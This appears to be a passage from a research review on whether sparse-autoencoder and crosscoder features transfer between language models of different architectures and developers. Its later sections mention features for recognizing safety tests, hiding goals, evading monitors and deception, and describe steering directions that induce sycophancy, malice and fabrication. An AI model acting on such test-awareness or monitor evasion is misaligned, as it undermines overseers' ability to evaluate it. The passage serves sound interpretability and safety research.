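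A fair comparison would use a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, with dictionaries trained in the same way. *Qwen-Scope* includes such dictionaries for the dense Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both sets have about 32,000 features per dictionary, with 50 active per token, and both models have a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. The Qwen Team reports that almost all of its dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features, whatever the architecture. But there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of how well the two sets reconstruct their models' activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* independently checks six dictionaries from the collection, all for the dense Qwen3-8B.

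Nobody seems to have published an experiment that matches features between a dense and a mixture-of-experts model by correlation, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia and Mamba. Existing dictionaries for the Qwen3 pair would allow a quick version. The main weakness of this test is that the two models differ greatly in size and ability, so the smaller model might lack a feature because it is weaker. The Qwen3.5 models are a worse choice because at least the smaller ones also replace some attention layers with recurrent ones.

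The models that Mankash and colleagues trained would suit the experiment better. Both kinds were trained on the same text in the same order, with two runs of each, so the comparison could include a seed control for both architectures. However, the mixture-of-experts model predicts text better, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.45 for the dense model. A larger dense model with the same loss as the mixture-of-experts model would help separate the effect of routing from the effect of better prediction.

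## What do dictionaries trained jointly on several model families show?

Jointly trained dictionaries show that one set of features can describe several dense transformers, and one partly recurrent model, nearly as well as a separate set for each. Because the training encourages shared features, these results don't show how many the models would share without that encouragement. Jiralerspong and Bricken used joint training to look for differences between models. The differences they could interpret seem to come from training data and post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) rather than from architecture, although their study design can't establish this.

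### Searching for differences between models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models. The first pair is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both are dense transformers with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so their architectures differ only in details. The second pair is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a dense model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen3 model further.

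Each pair of models had its own dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model, trained on the models' middle layers. The training data were 100 million pairs of activations aligned across tokenizers, half from web pages and half from chats. Of the 131,072 features, 90% were open to both models and 5% were reserved for each. The Llama–Qwen dictionary explained about 82% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

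One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the events of June 4, 1989. Amplifying the feature made it defend the Chinese government's actions, while suppressing the feature made it describe the protests and the military crackdown. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries.

Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway and a few others. With the feature amplified, it put the United States first in one category after another.

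GPT-OSS had a feature that made it call itself ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly invented them. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they had not expected the copyright one.

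The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication, but it is not independent because the model is derived from Qwen3.

All of these features got the maximum exclusivity score of 5, meaning that steering the other model with a translated version of each feature did not have a similar effect.

### Most exclusive features remain unexplained

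The political features are a tiny part of what the crosscoder placed in the reserved groups. For the Llama–Qwen pair, the numbers shrink as follows:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as differences in behavior | 4 | 1 |

A feature counted as interpretable if Claude Opus 4.1 could use its description to distinguish texts that activate it from random texts with at least 80% accuracy. Claude also did the flagging. By this count, five of 9,262 interpretable features led to a clear difference in behavior. The true number may be higher because nobody examined most of the features by hand.

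Most of the flagged features concern general safety topics, many of which appear in both models' reserved groups. Each group has features for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behavior through different mechanisms, but say the features could also be false positives. A simpler explanation is that the crosscoder filled some of its reserved places with concepts that both models have.

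The exclusivity score doesn't filter out these cases. A random sample of features with the maximum score includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap-year calculations and the Django web framework for Qwen. Both models very likely represent hiking trails and Django.

In one published example, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the feature scored 5. Qwen drifted into similar phrases in three of the five published examples, although the features had nothing to do with users. The constant vector added in the translation could cause this, or Qwen may break down this way when any large vector is added. Either way, a score of 5 can mean that the translation failed.

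The results also depend on the crosscoder's seed. Across three runs with 5% reserved for each model, Jiralerspong and Bricken list ten kinds of political or historical feature. Only the one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three. Four, including American exceptionalism, appeared in two runs, and five appeared in only one. Even the description of the consistent feature varied, covering authoritarian governments in general in the second run. Llama and Qwen were the same in every run, so a feature missing from one run is weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

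### Do the differences come from training or architecture?

The interpretable differences seem to come from training rather than architecture. A model has to learn a position on Taiwan's status, the name ChatGPT or a policy on song lyrics from its training text or post-training, because an attention mechanism or router could not supply these by itself. The Llama and Qwen models also differ little in architecture.

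But this result is less informative about differences in general, because Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Claude to flag features related to harmful or concerning content, such as censorship, prejudice, deception and violence. Claude would not have flagged a feature that tracks a token's position in a list or retrieves a name from much earlier in the text, though a change in attention or routing might affect such features. The screen was reasonable for a safety audit, but it would have missed most effects of architecture.

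The models in each pair also differ in training text, tokenizer, post-training and architecture, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their exclusive features come from. The GPT-OSS comparison is the only one between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, but the differences it highlighted would be unsurprising between two dense models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Separating the causes would take a seed control and pairs of models that differ in only one respect, such as those Mankash and colleagues trained.

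Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the 5% figure rather than measuring it, and they also trained versions with 1% and 3%. Their standard crosscoder, which had no reserved features, suggests a much lower rate of difference. Among the 500 features that leaned most toward Llama, the median relative decoder norm was 0.88. Under the 0.95 cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use, fewer than 250 features, or 0.2% of the dictionary, would be exclusive to Llama, and the same holds for Qwen. Standard crosscoders are biased toward shared features, so 0.2% may be too low, but nothing in the study shows that 5% is closer to the truth.

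The dictionary's shared features could be used to transfer behaviors from Llama to Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the features that matched more closely. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user much as Llama had. Directions for malice and for making up facts also transferred.

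No single feature could have done this, since the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the sycophancy direction. The evidence consists of example responses rather than success rates, with no comparison to ten randomly chosen features. Still, it would be surprising if mismatched features produced flattery in particular.

### One dictionary for four model families

The other approach is to train a dictionary whose features are shared across models from the start. This idea comes from research on vision models, where Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders in 2025. For each batch of images, one vision model is chosen at random and its activations are encoded as features. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations of all the models from those features.

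Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, adapted this idea to four language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models come from different developers and have different tokenizers, but all four are dense transformers. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on each token. It covers one layer of each model, about 85% of the way through.

Each model keeps its own encoder and decoder. What the models share is the numbering of the features and, during training, the choice of which ones are active. Half the time, the four models make this choice together. If $\mathbf{a}^m$ is the list of feature activations that model $m$'s encoder produces, the active set is then

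$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{\mathbf{a}^m}{\|\mathbf{a}^m\|}\right)$$

Dividing by the length gives every model equal weight, even though their typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand. The other half of the time, one randomly chosen model determines the active features for all four, so that the dictionary can later be used with any one model alone. The training loss penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activations, both from its own features and, after correcting for scale, from another model's features.

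When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. The headline figure of 96.6% is the ratio of the two. When Ognev and colleagues ran the models on activations reconstructed with the shared dictionary, predictions were almost as good as with separate dictionaries.

In Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, the same feature's activations in two models had a median correlation of 0.785. When they trained separate dictionaries and paired each feature with its best match, the median was 0.43.

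In a similar test of separate dictionaries, the median best match was 0.45 between different models and 0.77 between two dictionaries for the same Qwen3 model, a gap of 0.32. The corresponding gap for Pythia and Mamba in Wang and colleagues' study was only about 0.13, although Mamba has no attention. Unlike the four transformers in the first comparison, Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text with the same tokenizer.

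This suggests that data and tokenizer affect feature matching more than architecture does. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues averaged over all layers and searched every layer of the other model for a match, while Ognev and colleagues compared single late layers.

### How much of the agreement is built in?

A dictionary trained to be shared can't by itself show that models share features. Suppose one model has a distinct direction for "free" in the sense of costing nothing, and another doesn't. The second model's activations probably still contain enough information to tell when the word has that sense. Training can build an encoder that extracts this information from the second model, and the dictionary feature will then fire on the same text in both. That would show that both models have the information, but not that both had a distinct direction for it.

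Ognev and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective by removing the part of the loss that measures how well one model can be rebuilt from another's features. The dictionary still described each model about as well, reaching 94.3% of the quality of separate dictionaries, compared with 94.5% before. But the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance explained when rebuilding one model from another's features fell from 0.60 to 0.04. So two dictionaries can fit the same four models about equally well but give very different estimates of how much the models have in common. These figures come from an earlier version with less data.

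The shared dictionary's median correlation between different models is 0.785, slightly higher than the 0.77 between two dictionaries trained separately on one model. Qwen3 can't have more in common with Llama than with itself, so the 0.785 can't be read as a measure of how similar the models are. Joint training raises the correlation by removing the arbitrary choices that make separate dictionaries disagree, which is still useful.

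Letting each model choose its features alone answers part of the objection. If all the models have to use the same active set, their activations will correlate partly because of that rule. Ognev and colleagues therefore measured the correlations both ways, and compared their method with universal sparse autoencoders and with SPARC, another method from vision research:

| Method | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, each model alone |
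|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | Not applicable | 0.00 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterward | Not applicable | 0.43 |

SPARC scored best when features were chosen jointly, but its median correlation fell to zero when they were not. The zero is somewhat misleading because it comes from many rarely used features, and a core of about 7,600 features still matched across SPARC's models. But the drop shows that a high correlation can be mostly an artifact of choosing features jointly.

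When SharedSAE selected features separately for each of its four models, an average of 59 of the 128 features were common to all four. Random matching that preserved how often each feature fires gave about three. Features that respond to just one token can't explain most of this agreement, because they make up less than 2% of the features.

Testing the encoders separately still doesn't remove the influence of joint training, because they had already learned to agree. Ognev and colleagues also don't seem to have run the control with untrained networks. A jointly trained dictionary could find agreement even in those networks, based on which tokens are present.

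### Adding models to a finished dictionary

A stronger test is whether the features also work for a model that wasn't used to learn them. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and then trained a new encoder and decoder to connect the fourth. They did this four times, leaving out a different model each time.

"Frozen" here means only that attaching a new model doesn't change when the features fire in the original models. The new model gets its own direction for each of the 32,768 features, so it has as many free parameters as it would with a separate dictionary. It's therefore not very surprising that the attached models, using their own feature selections, reached 97% to 98% of the variance explained by separate dictionaries.

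The result is more informative when the original models determine which features are active and the attached model determines only their strengths. Reconstructions of the attached models then still explained 94% to 96% as much variance as those models' own dictionaries did. So most of what a dictionary captures in one of these models can be rebuilt from features selected by the others.

Ognev and colleagues attached one model with a substantially different architecture, Qwen3.5-2B, to the four-model dictionary. Three of every four blocks in this model use Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Young studied, and the fourth uses ordinary attention. It did about as well as the held-out transformers:

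| | Held-out transformers | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained relative to own dictionary, original models choosing | 94% to 96% | 94% |
| Variance explained relative to own dictionary, new model choosing | 97% to 98% | 97% |
| Median correlation with the original models' features | 0.785 | 0.784 |

The result in the second row depends on using the new model alone to select features half the time during training. Without this, Qwen3.5-2B reached only about 43% of its own dictionary's explained variance when it alone was used to select features.

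This is the only result from these shared dictionaries that bears directly on a large change in architecture. It suggests that the recurrent layers don't prevent Qwen3.5 from representing most of what the transformers' features capture. The good fit doesn't seem to depend on the original group including another Qwen model, since under a joint choice Qwen3.5's median correlations with the four original models ranged only from 0.90 to 0.91.

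The result is weaker evidence about fully recurrent models, because Qwen3.5-2B keeps attention in a quarter of its blocks. Ognev and colleagues took activations from layer 20 of 24, after several attention blocks had written to the residual stream. They did not attach a pure state-space model, such as Mamba, or a mixture-of-experts model.

They also attached Hunyuan-1.8B, a dense transformer from Tencent, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the post-trained version of one of the original models. When features were selected for each model individually, both did slightly better than with separate dictionaries. The Llama result is consistent with the idea that post-training causes the most visible differences between models, because a few features for refusals or a model's identity would contribute little to the total variance. A dictionary could miss them and still score well.

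### Do labels and effects carry over?

A shared dictionary would save a lot of work if a description written for a feature in one model also held in the others. Ognev and colleagues tested whether descriptions hold across models, using 100 features. A language model described each feature, and an automated procedure scored how well the description fit the feature in every model.

Clear descriptions carried over well. Each feature's clearest description had an average clarity score of 0.89 out of 1 across all four models, but only 30% of the features had a description clear enough to include. Coverage was also low in the separate dictionaries, where an even smaller share of features met a similar standard.

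In another test, they had separate descriptions written from each model's examples and then compared them. For 88 of 90 features, all four descriptions named the same concept. They had picked the 90 features from those that many models used and that correlated well across models, so the result applies to good matches rather than typical ones. Only 15 of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse.

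The transfer of descriptions between models is only partly independent evidence that the models share features. Training never used the descriptions, but if it makes a feature fire on the same text in four models, a description of that text will fit all four. The test shows that the features are consistent enough to label once, but it adds little to the evidence that the models had the same features before joint training.

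A feature's effect on a model's output is better evidence, because the training loss doesn't reward similar effects. Ognev and colleagues amplified each of 280 selected features in every model and listed the 30 tokens it made more likely. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This understates the agreement because it misses translations. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

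Steering the models with 12 features, at the strength of a typical strong activation, raised the share of responses containing the target concept by 16 to 22 percentage points. Random features had almost no effect. Features for whole topics worked best. Those that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never steered any of the models.

These tests suggest that the models represent broad topics similarly, but they don't show that each feature plays the same role across models. Ognev and colleagues describe the agreement in function as partial. Their scores for how much a feature influences output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models.

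Ognev and colleagues also searched for features that only one model has. They started with features that one model used much more than the others, then checked whether the other models' encoders responded to the same text. Only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of those were in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method reserved 5% of its dictionary for each model's exclusive features, whereas Ognev and colleagues trained theirs to avoid such features, which explains most of the difference.

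### A shared space for models that already align

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a shared dictionary differently. They first trained a common space of 3,072 dimensions into which each model's activations can be translated, then trained one ordinary sparse autoencoder on it. They call this space a universal activation interface. They trained the interface on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and attached OLMo-2-7B afterward.

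The dictionary has 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each input. To compare two models, Kim and colleagues gave them the same text and computed the Jaccard similarity between their sets of active features. The average similarity was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, including pairs with OLMo, which means that two models share about 24 of their 32 active features.

Kim and colleagues compare this with a random overlap of about 0.001, which assumes that all features fire equally often. Accounting for features that fire more often would raise the chance level, but probably to well below 0.6.

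The objection that sharing is built in applies even more strongly here. Part of the training loss pulls the models' representations of the same text together and pushes those of different texts apart. All the models use the same encoder, so similar vectors will activate similar features. OLMo was not used to train the dictionary, but its translation into the common space was trained to match the average of the other four models. The overlap of about 0.6 therefore mainly measures how well the translations work.

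Kim and colleagues also tested whether each candidate model was similar enough to Llama-3.2-3B to include. They fitted a linear map between the two models, then checked whether the closest match to a translated activation, among 4,096 options, was the one for the same text. Four of the nine candidates succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues excluded the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which succeeded less than 5% of the time.

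All five rejected models are dense transformers, so recurrence or routing can't explain why they failed. A lack of common features may not explain it either. Ognev and colleagues successfully included a smaller Gemma 3 model, using a method that allows for large differences in activation scale. A simple linear map can fail for technical reasons, such as a few extreme activations, even if two models represent much the same things. If Mamba or a mixture-of-experts model failed this test, that would therefore be weak evidence about its architecture.

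The shared dictionary was also less accurate than separate ones. Replacing a model's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for a separate dictionary. Kim and colleagues report that the shared dictionary keeps 94% to 99% of the separate one's usefulness, but their baseline is deleting the activation entirely, which damages the model so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well.

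In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used the common space to move computation between models. They ran one model up to its middle layer, translated its activation at the last token, and used a second model's upper layers to finish the prediction. The result matched the second model's usual prediction 72% to 88% of the time, whereas the two models normally agreed 59% to 67% of the time. The second model could therefore use the translated activation, but it didn't depend on the translation alone, because it still had its own activations for all the earlier tokens.

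Kim and colleagues later attached ten more models to the interface, with 1.2 billion to 14.8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. These are also all dense transformers, so the results extend the evidence to more model families but not to other architectures. The interface has not yet been tested on state-space, hybrid or mixture-of-experts models.

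## What can be inferred about frontier models whose architecture is undisclosed?

Sparse autoencoders would probably work on any closed frontier model that has a residual stream, and would probably find many common features already known from open models. Outsiders have much less reason to expect that a particular feature of an open model exists in a closed one or has the same function there.

### What developers have disclosed

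The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers data sources, the company's web crawler and the aims of post-training, but not the architecture. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture and number of parameters of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest version generates text up to 30% faster than version 5.1, at a lower price. A new architecture could explain these changes, but so could better hardware or software.

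In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI called the model a transformer and withheld further details of its architecture. The company's open-weight gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, but its closed models may have a different design.

Google has disclosed somewhat more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers that take text, images and audio. It does not give the number of experts or the share of them that each token uses. The description is also old, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several later generations, up to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

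Developers of open-weight models can't hide the architecture, because anyone can inspect the files. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion and uses 32 billion for each token. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a family of dense and mixture-of-experts models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, including a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in raw audio and image patches without separate encoders. The Qwen3.5 models replace some attention layers with recurrent ones.

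It is reasonable to guess that a closed frontier model uses a mixture of experts, and it may also use recurrence. However, the evidence on sparse autoencoder features in mixture-of-experts models is among the weakest available.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

When people say that interpretability results transfer to a new model, they may mean any of four things. In the table, each claim is stronger than the one above it:

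| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The method works on the new model | A dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations well and has more meaningful features than one for an untrained copy |
| The new model has some feature for the same concept | A feature that fires on new examples of the concept and not on similar text without it |
| Labels or directions carry over | A label from the old model that predicts where the matched feature fires in the new one, or a translated direction with the intended effect |
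| The feature plays the same causal role | The same interventions in both models, with similar effects on many prompts |

Suppose researchers find a feature in an open model that fires when a prompt looks like a safety test. The first claim implies only that a dictionary for a closed model would be useful. If the second is true, the closed model would also have such a feature. The third would let researchers find that feature with the label they already have, or build a monitor from a translated direction. But they would need the fourth to predict that suppressing the feature makes the closed model behave as if nobody were testing it.

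Anthropic and OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024, so the method can be applied to closed models. Claude 3 Sonnet's features for famous places and errors in code show that at least some familiar concepts appear in a closed model. Evidence that findings transfer between models comes from small open models, where some feature labels held across model families and some steering directions worked in both Llama and Qwen.

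The fourth claim has the least support. Even in the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained, features had only partly similar effects on the output of different models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that finding similar structures inside two models isn't enough to show that the structures represent the same thing.

### Does similar data produce similar features?

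The usual argument for transfer from open to frontier models has two premises: a model's training data largely determines its features, and frontier models learn from much the same data as open models. If both are true, their features should be similar.

The match between Pythia and Mamba gives the first premise some support. Both models learned from the same text, and changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only a few hundredths. This suggests that architecture matters little in small models, but the experiment did not test how much different data would change the features.

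*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence against the premise. It compares models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. In the middle layers, similarity depended more on whether attention covers only earlier tokens or the whole text than on the model's developer or the source of its training data. A second measure was inconclusive. Models that attend to the whole text are also usually trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, so the training task could explain the result.

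The second premise is probably true of ordinary web text. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Open models are also trained on public internet text, so their data will cover many of the same facts, languages and programming libraries. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the private and synthetic data overlap across models.

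The two premises are also in tension, because the more a model's features depend on its training data, the more a company's private data should change them. The argument is therefore strongest for concepts that are common on the web and weakest for anything a company teaches its model separately.

### Do capable models converge anyway?

The argument would depend less on data if capable models became similar regardless of their training data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues suggested in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from text and another from images.

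Their main measure asks whether two models agree on which inputs are most similar. For each input $i$, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbors in each model and computes the overlap:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

If the two models agree on 3 of an input's 10 nearest neighbors, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with $k = 10$, and found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

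*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse agreement. Among 1,024 items, the closest match to a photo of a car may be some other vehicle, and a language model given the caption can easily pick the same one. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. In the paper's experiments, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

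*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbors out of 15 million is a much stricter standard than ten out of 1,024. Scale does explain part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because agreement fell far less when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way for two language models or two vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend stops for newer models. Of the 55 language models they tested, those that did best on reasoning benchmarks were no more similar to the vision model than the weaker models on the old trend line. So one can't assume that a frontier model will agree more closely with other models just because it is more capable.

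In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores, including CKA, rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the representations haven't become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the trend in CKA disappeared, but agreement about near neighbors remained. A comparison between a small open model and a very large closed one would need the same correction.

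These criticisms mostly concern text and images, and language models agree with one another much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They compared how the models ranked the captions by similarity within each image category, and the rank correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that different language models organize descriptions of everyday objects in similar ways.

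Two models could have a similarity score of 0.98 and still differ in thousands of rare features, because a feature that is active on one caption in 10,000 has almost no effect on the ranking. Comparing models on captions also doesn't test how they represent their own situation, a long proof or a user's intentions.

### Which features should recur?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more specific prediction. They assume that a model builds its representation of a text $x$ from a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms:

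$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Each column of $A$ is an atom's direction, and $z(x)$ holds the strengths of the atoms, of which at most $K$ are active on any text. There may be far more atoms than a dictionary has room for. Their main theorem, the recovery principle, concerns a dictionary with $m$ features that reconstructs the representations nearly as well as its size permits. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms ranked from most to least common. Under some conditions on the data, the dictionary is guaranteed to learn atom $i$ if

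$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked below $m$. An atom is safe if it is common compared with everything that the dictionary has to leave out.

This guarantee covers only atoms near the top of the ranking. If frequency falls with the square of the rank, so that the tenth atom is 100 times rarer than the first, the sum is about $p_1/m$ and the guarantee covers roughly the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. For a dictionary of 131,072 features and a $C$ of 1, that is about 360 atoms. Covering ten times as many would take a dictionary 100 times as large. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recover far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, but still recover the common ones first.

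The theory was tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. These were Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's open model Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries for the same model, and common features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their features. This second test varied the text used to train the dictionaries, not the model, so it doesn't support the premise that training data determines a model's features.

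The theory doesn't imply that two models have the same atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a further hypothesis, and they compared the Google and Nvidia models to explore it. They ran both on about 89 million texts and paired features one to one:

| Correlation required | Matched features | Share of each 131,072-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 11,000 | 8% |
| 0.5 | About 27,000 | 21% |

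These shares are fairly low. For a rough comparison, two dictionaries of the same size for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's study, which used a different matching rule. Larger dictionaries have more matches, but the matched share generally falls, as one would expect if the added features are rarer and harder to reproduce.

Individual pairs show why the counts should be interpreted carefully. Two features for telescopes have a correlation of 0.60, but Nvidia's also fires on microscope lenses and a place called Lens Creek. Two features for trade tariffs have a correlation of 0.65, but only Google's fires on the French name of the Smoot–Hawley Act, an American tariff law. The features in another pair both fire on sentences that clarify what a term usually refers to, but their correlation is 0.35, too low to count as a match under either threshold.

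The theory also suggests why two laboratories' dictionaries might represent the same concept differently. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, cats and dogs. A dictionary with room for three features can learn each atom separately. One with room for only two will tend to learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no feature will fire on all pets. Allowing too few active features per text has a similar effect.

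Peng and colleagues think this happened in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio are close together. In their view, each direction includes a shared atom for San Francisco. If they're right, a public dictionary trained with different settings might not match some of these features, even on the same model.

The main limit on this evidence is that embedding models are trained to produce one summary of a text, whereas a chat model's residual stream also carries the information the model needs to choose the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

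### Why rare and complex features have the least support

For safety, the most useful features to carry over might be those for hiding a goal, recognizing a test or planning to evade a monitor. Such features are probably rare in ordinary text, and rare features are less likely to appear in a dictionary. Rare features match poorly even between two dictionaries for the same model.

Standard comparisons also use too little text to test rare features. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens should fire about 0.1 times in the 1 million tokens that Wang and colleagues used, and about ten times in the 100 million aligned pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Researchers can write prompts that bring out the concept, but then the features may match because of the prompts' wording. A better test would include stories, chat logs and code that involve the same concept in different words, along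 with similar examples that don't involve it.

Complex features also tend to correlate only moderately, even between similar models, and a moderate score can hide a difference in meaning. For example, a deception feature that represents "a character in this text is lying" and one that represents "the answer I am about to give is false" might both fire on many of the same passages in a novel, but the difference between them would matter a great deal.

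Some features that matter for safety respond to common chat requests, such as those for hacking instructions or medical advice. Both Llama and Qwen have features for these requests. The evidence that features transfer between models is stronger for these topics than for a model's private plans.

### Reasons the results might not carry over

The most obvious gap between the models studied and frontier models is size. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba used models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest model in Jiralerspong and Bricken's study has about 20 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 30 times as many, and the sizes of the leading closed models are unknown.

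A larger model might keep the smaller one's features and add many more. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the features those models use for such work. A search for the small model's features in the large one could then find nearly all of them and still miss the features that only the large model has.

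Post-training differs between companies, and the clearest differences between models in Jiralerspong and Bricken's study, such as features for political censorship and copyright refusals, seem to come from training. Features of this kind also affect how a model treats its users. Anthropic states that it trains Claude toward the values in its published constitution, so features related to those values may have no close counterpart in other companies' models.

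Unknown components are harder to assess. Nearly all the comparisons so far rely on a residual stream with one vector per token. A closed model could combine experts, recurrence and direct image input, and nobody has measured how the combination of those changes affects features. If a model kept important information in a large recurrent state, a dictionary for its residual stream would miss some of it. If a company replaced the residual stream with something else, even the first and weakest claim in the table would need new evidence.

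### What laboratories have published about their own models

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are more than two years old, and companies have since mostly used features to study changes within one model. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used features to compare versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and follow how signs of evaluation awareness emerged during training. OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and found "persona" features that help explain why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave more widely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes a section analyzing the model's internals. Google's public dictionaries, Gemma Scope, cover its open Gemma models.

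Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids most of the problems of matching, but it doesn't show whether other companies' models have the same features.

No published study seems to compare the residual-stream features of a closed frontier model with those of an open one. Even Jiralerspong and Bricken, who worked with Anthropic's support, compared only open-weight models. The test of Gemini Embedding 2 comes closest. It was possible because an embedding model's output is an activation vector, so anyone who can use the model can collect those vectors and train a dictionary on them.

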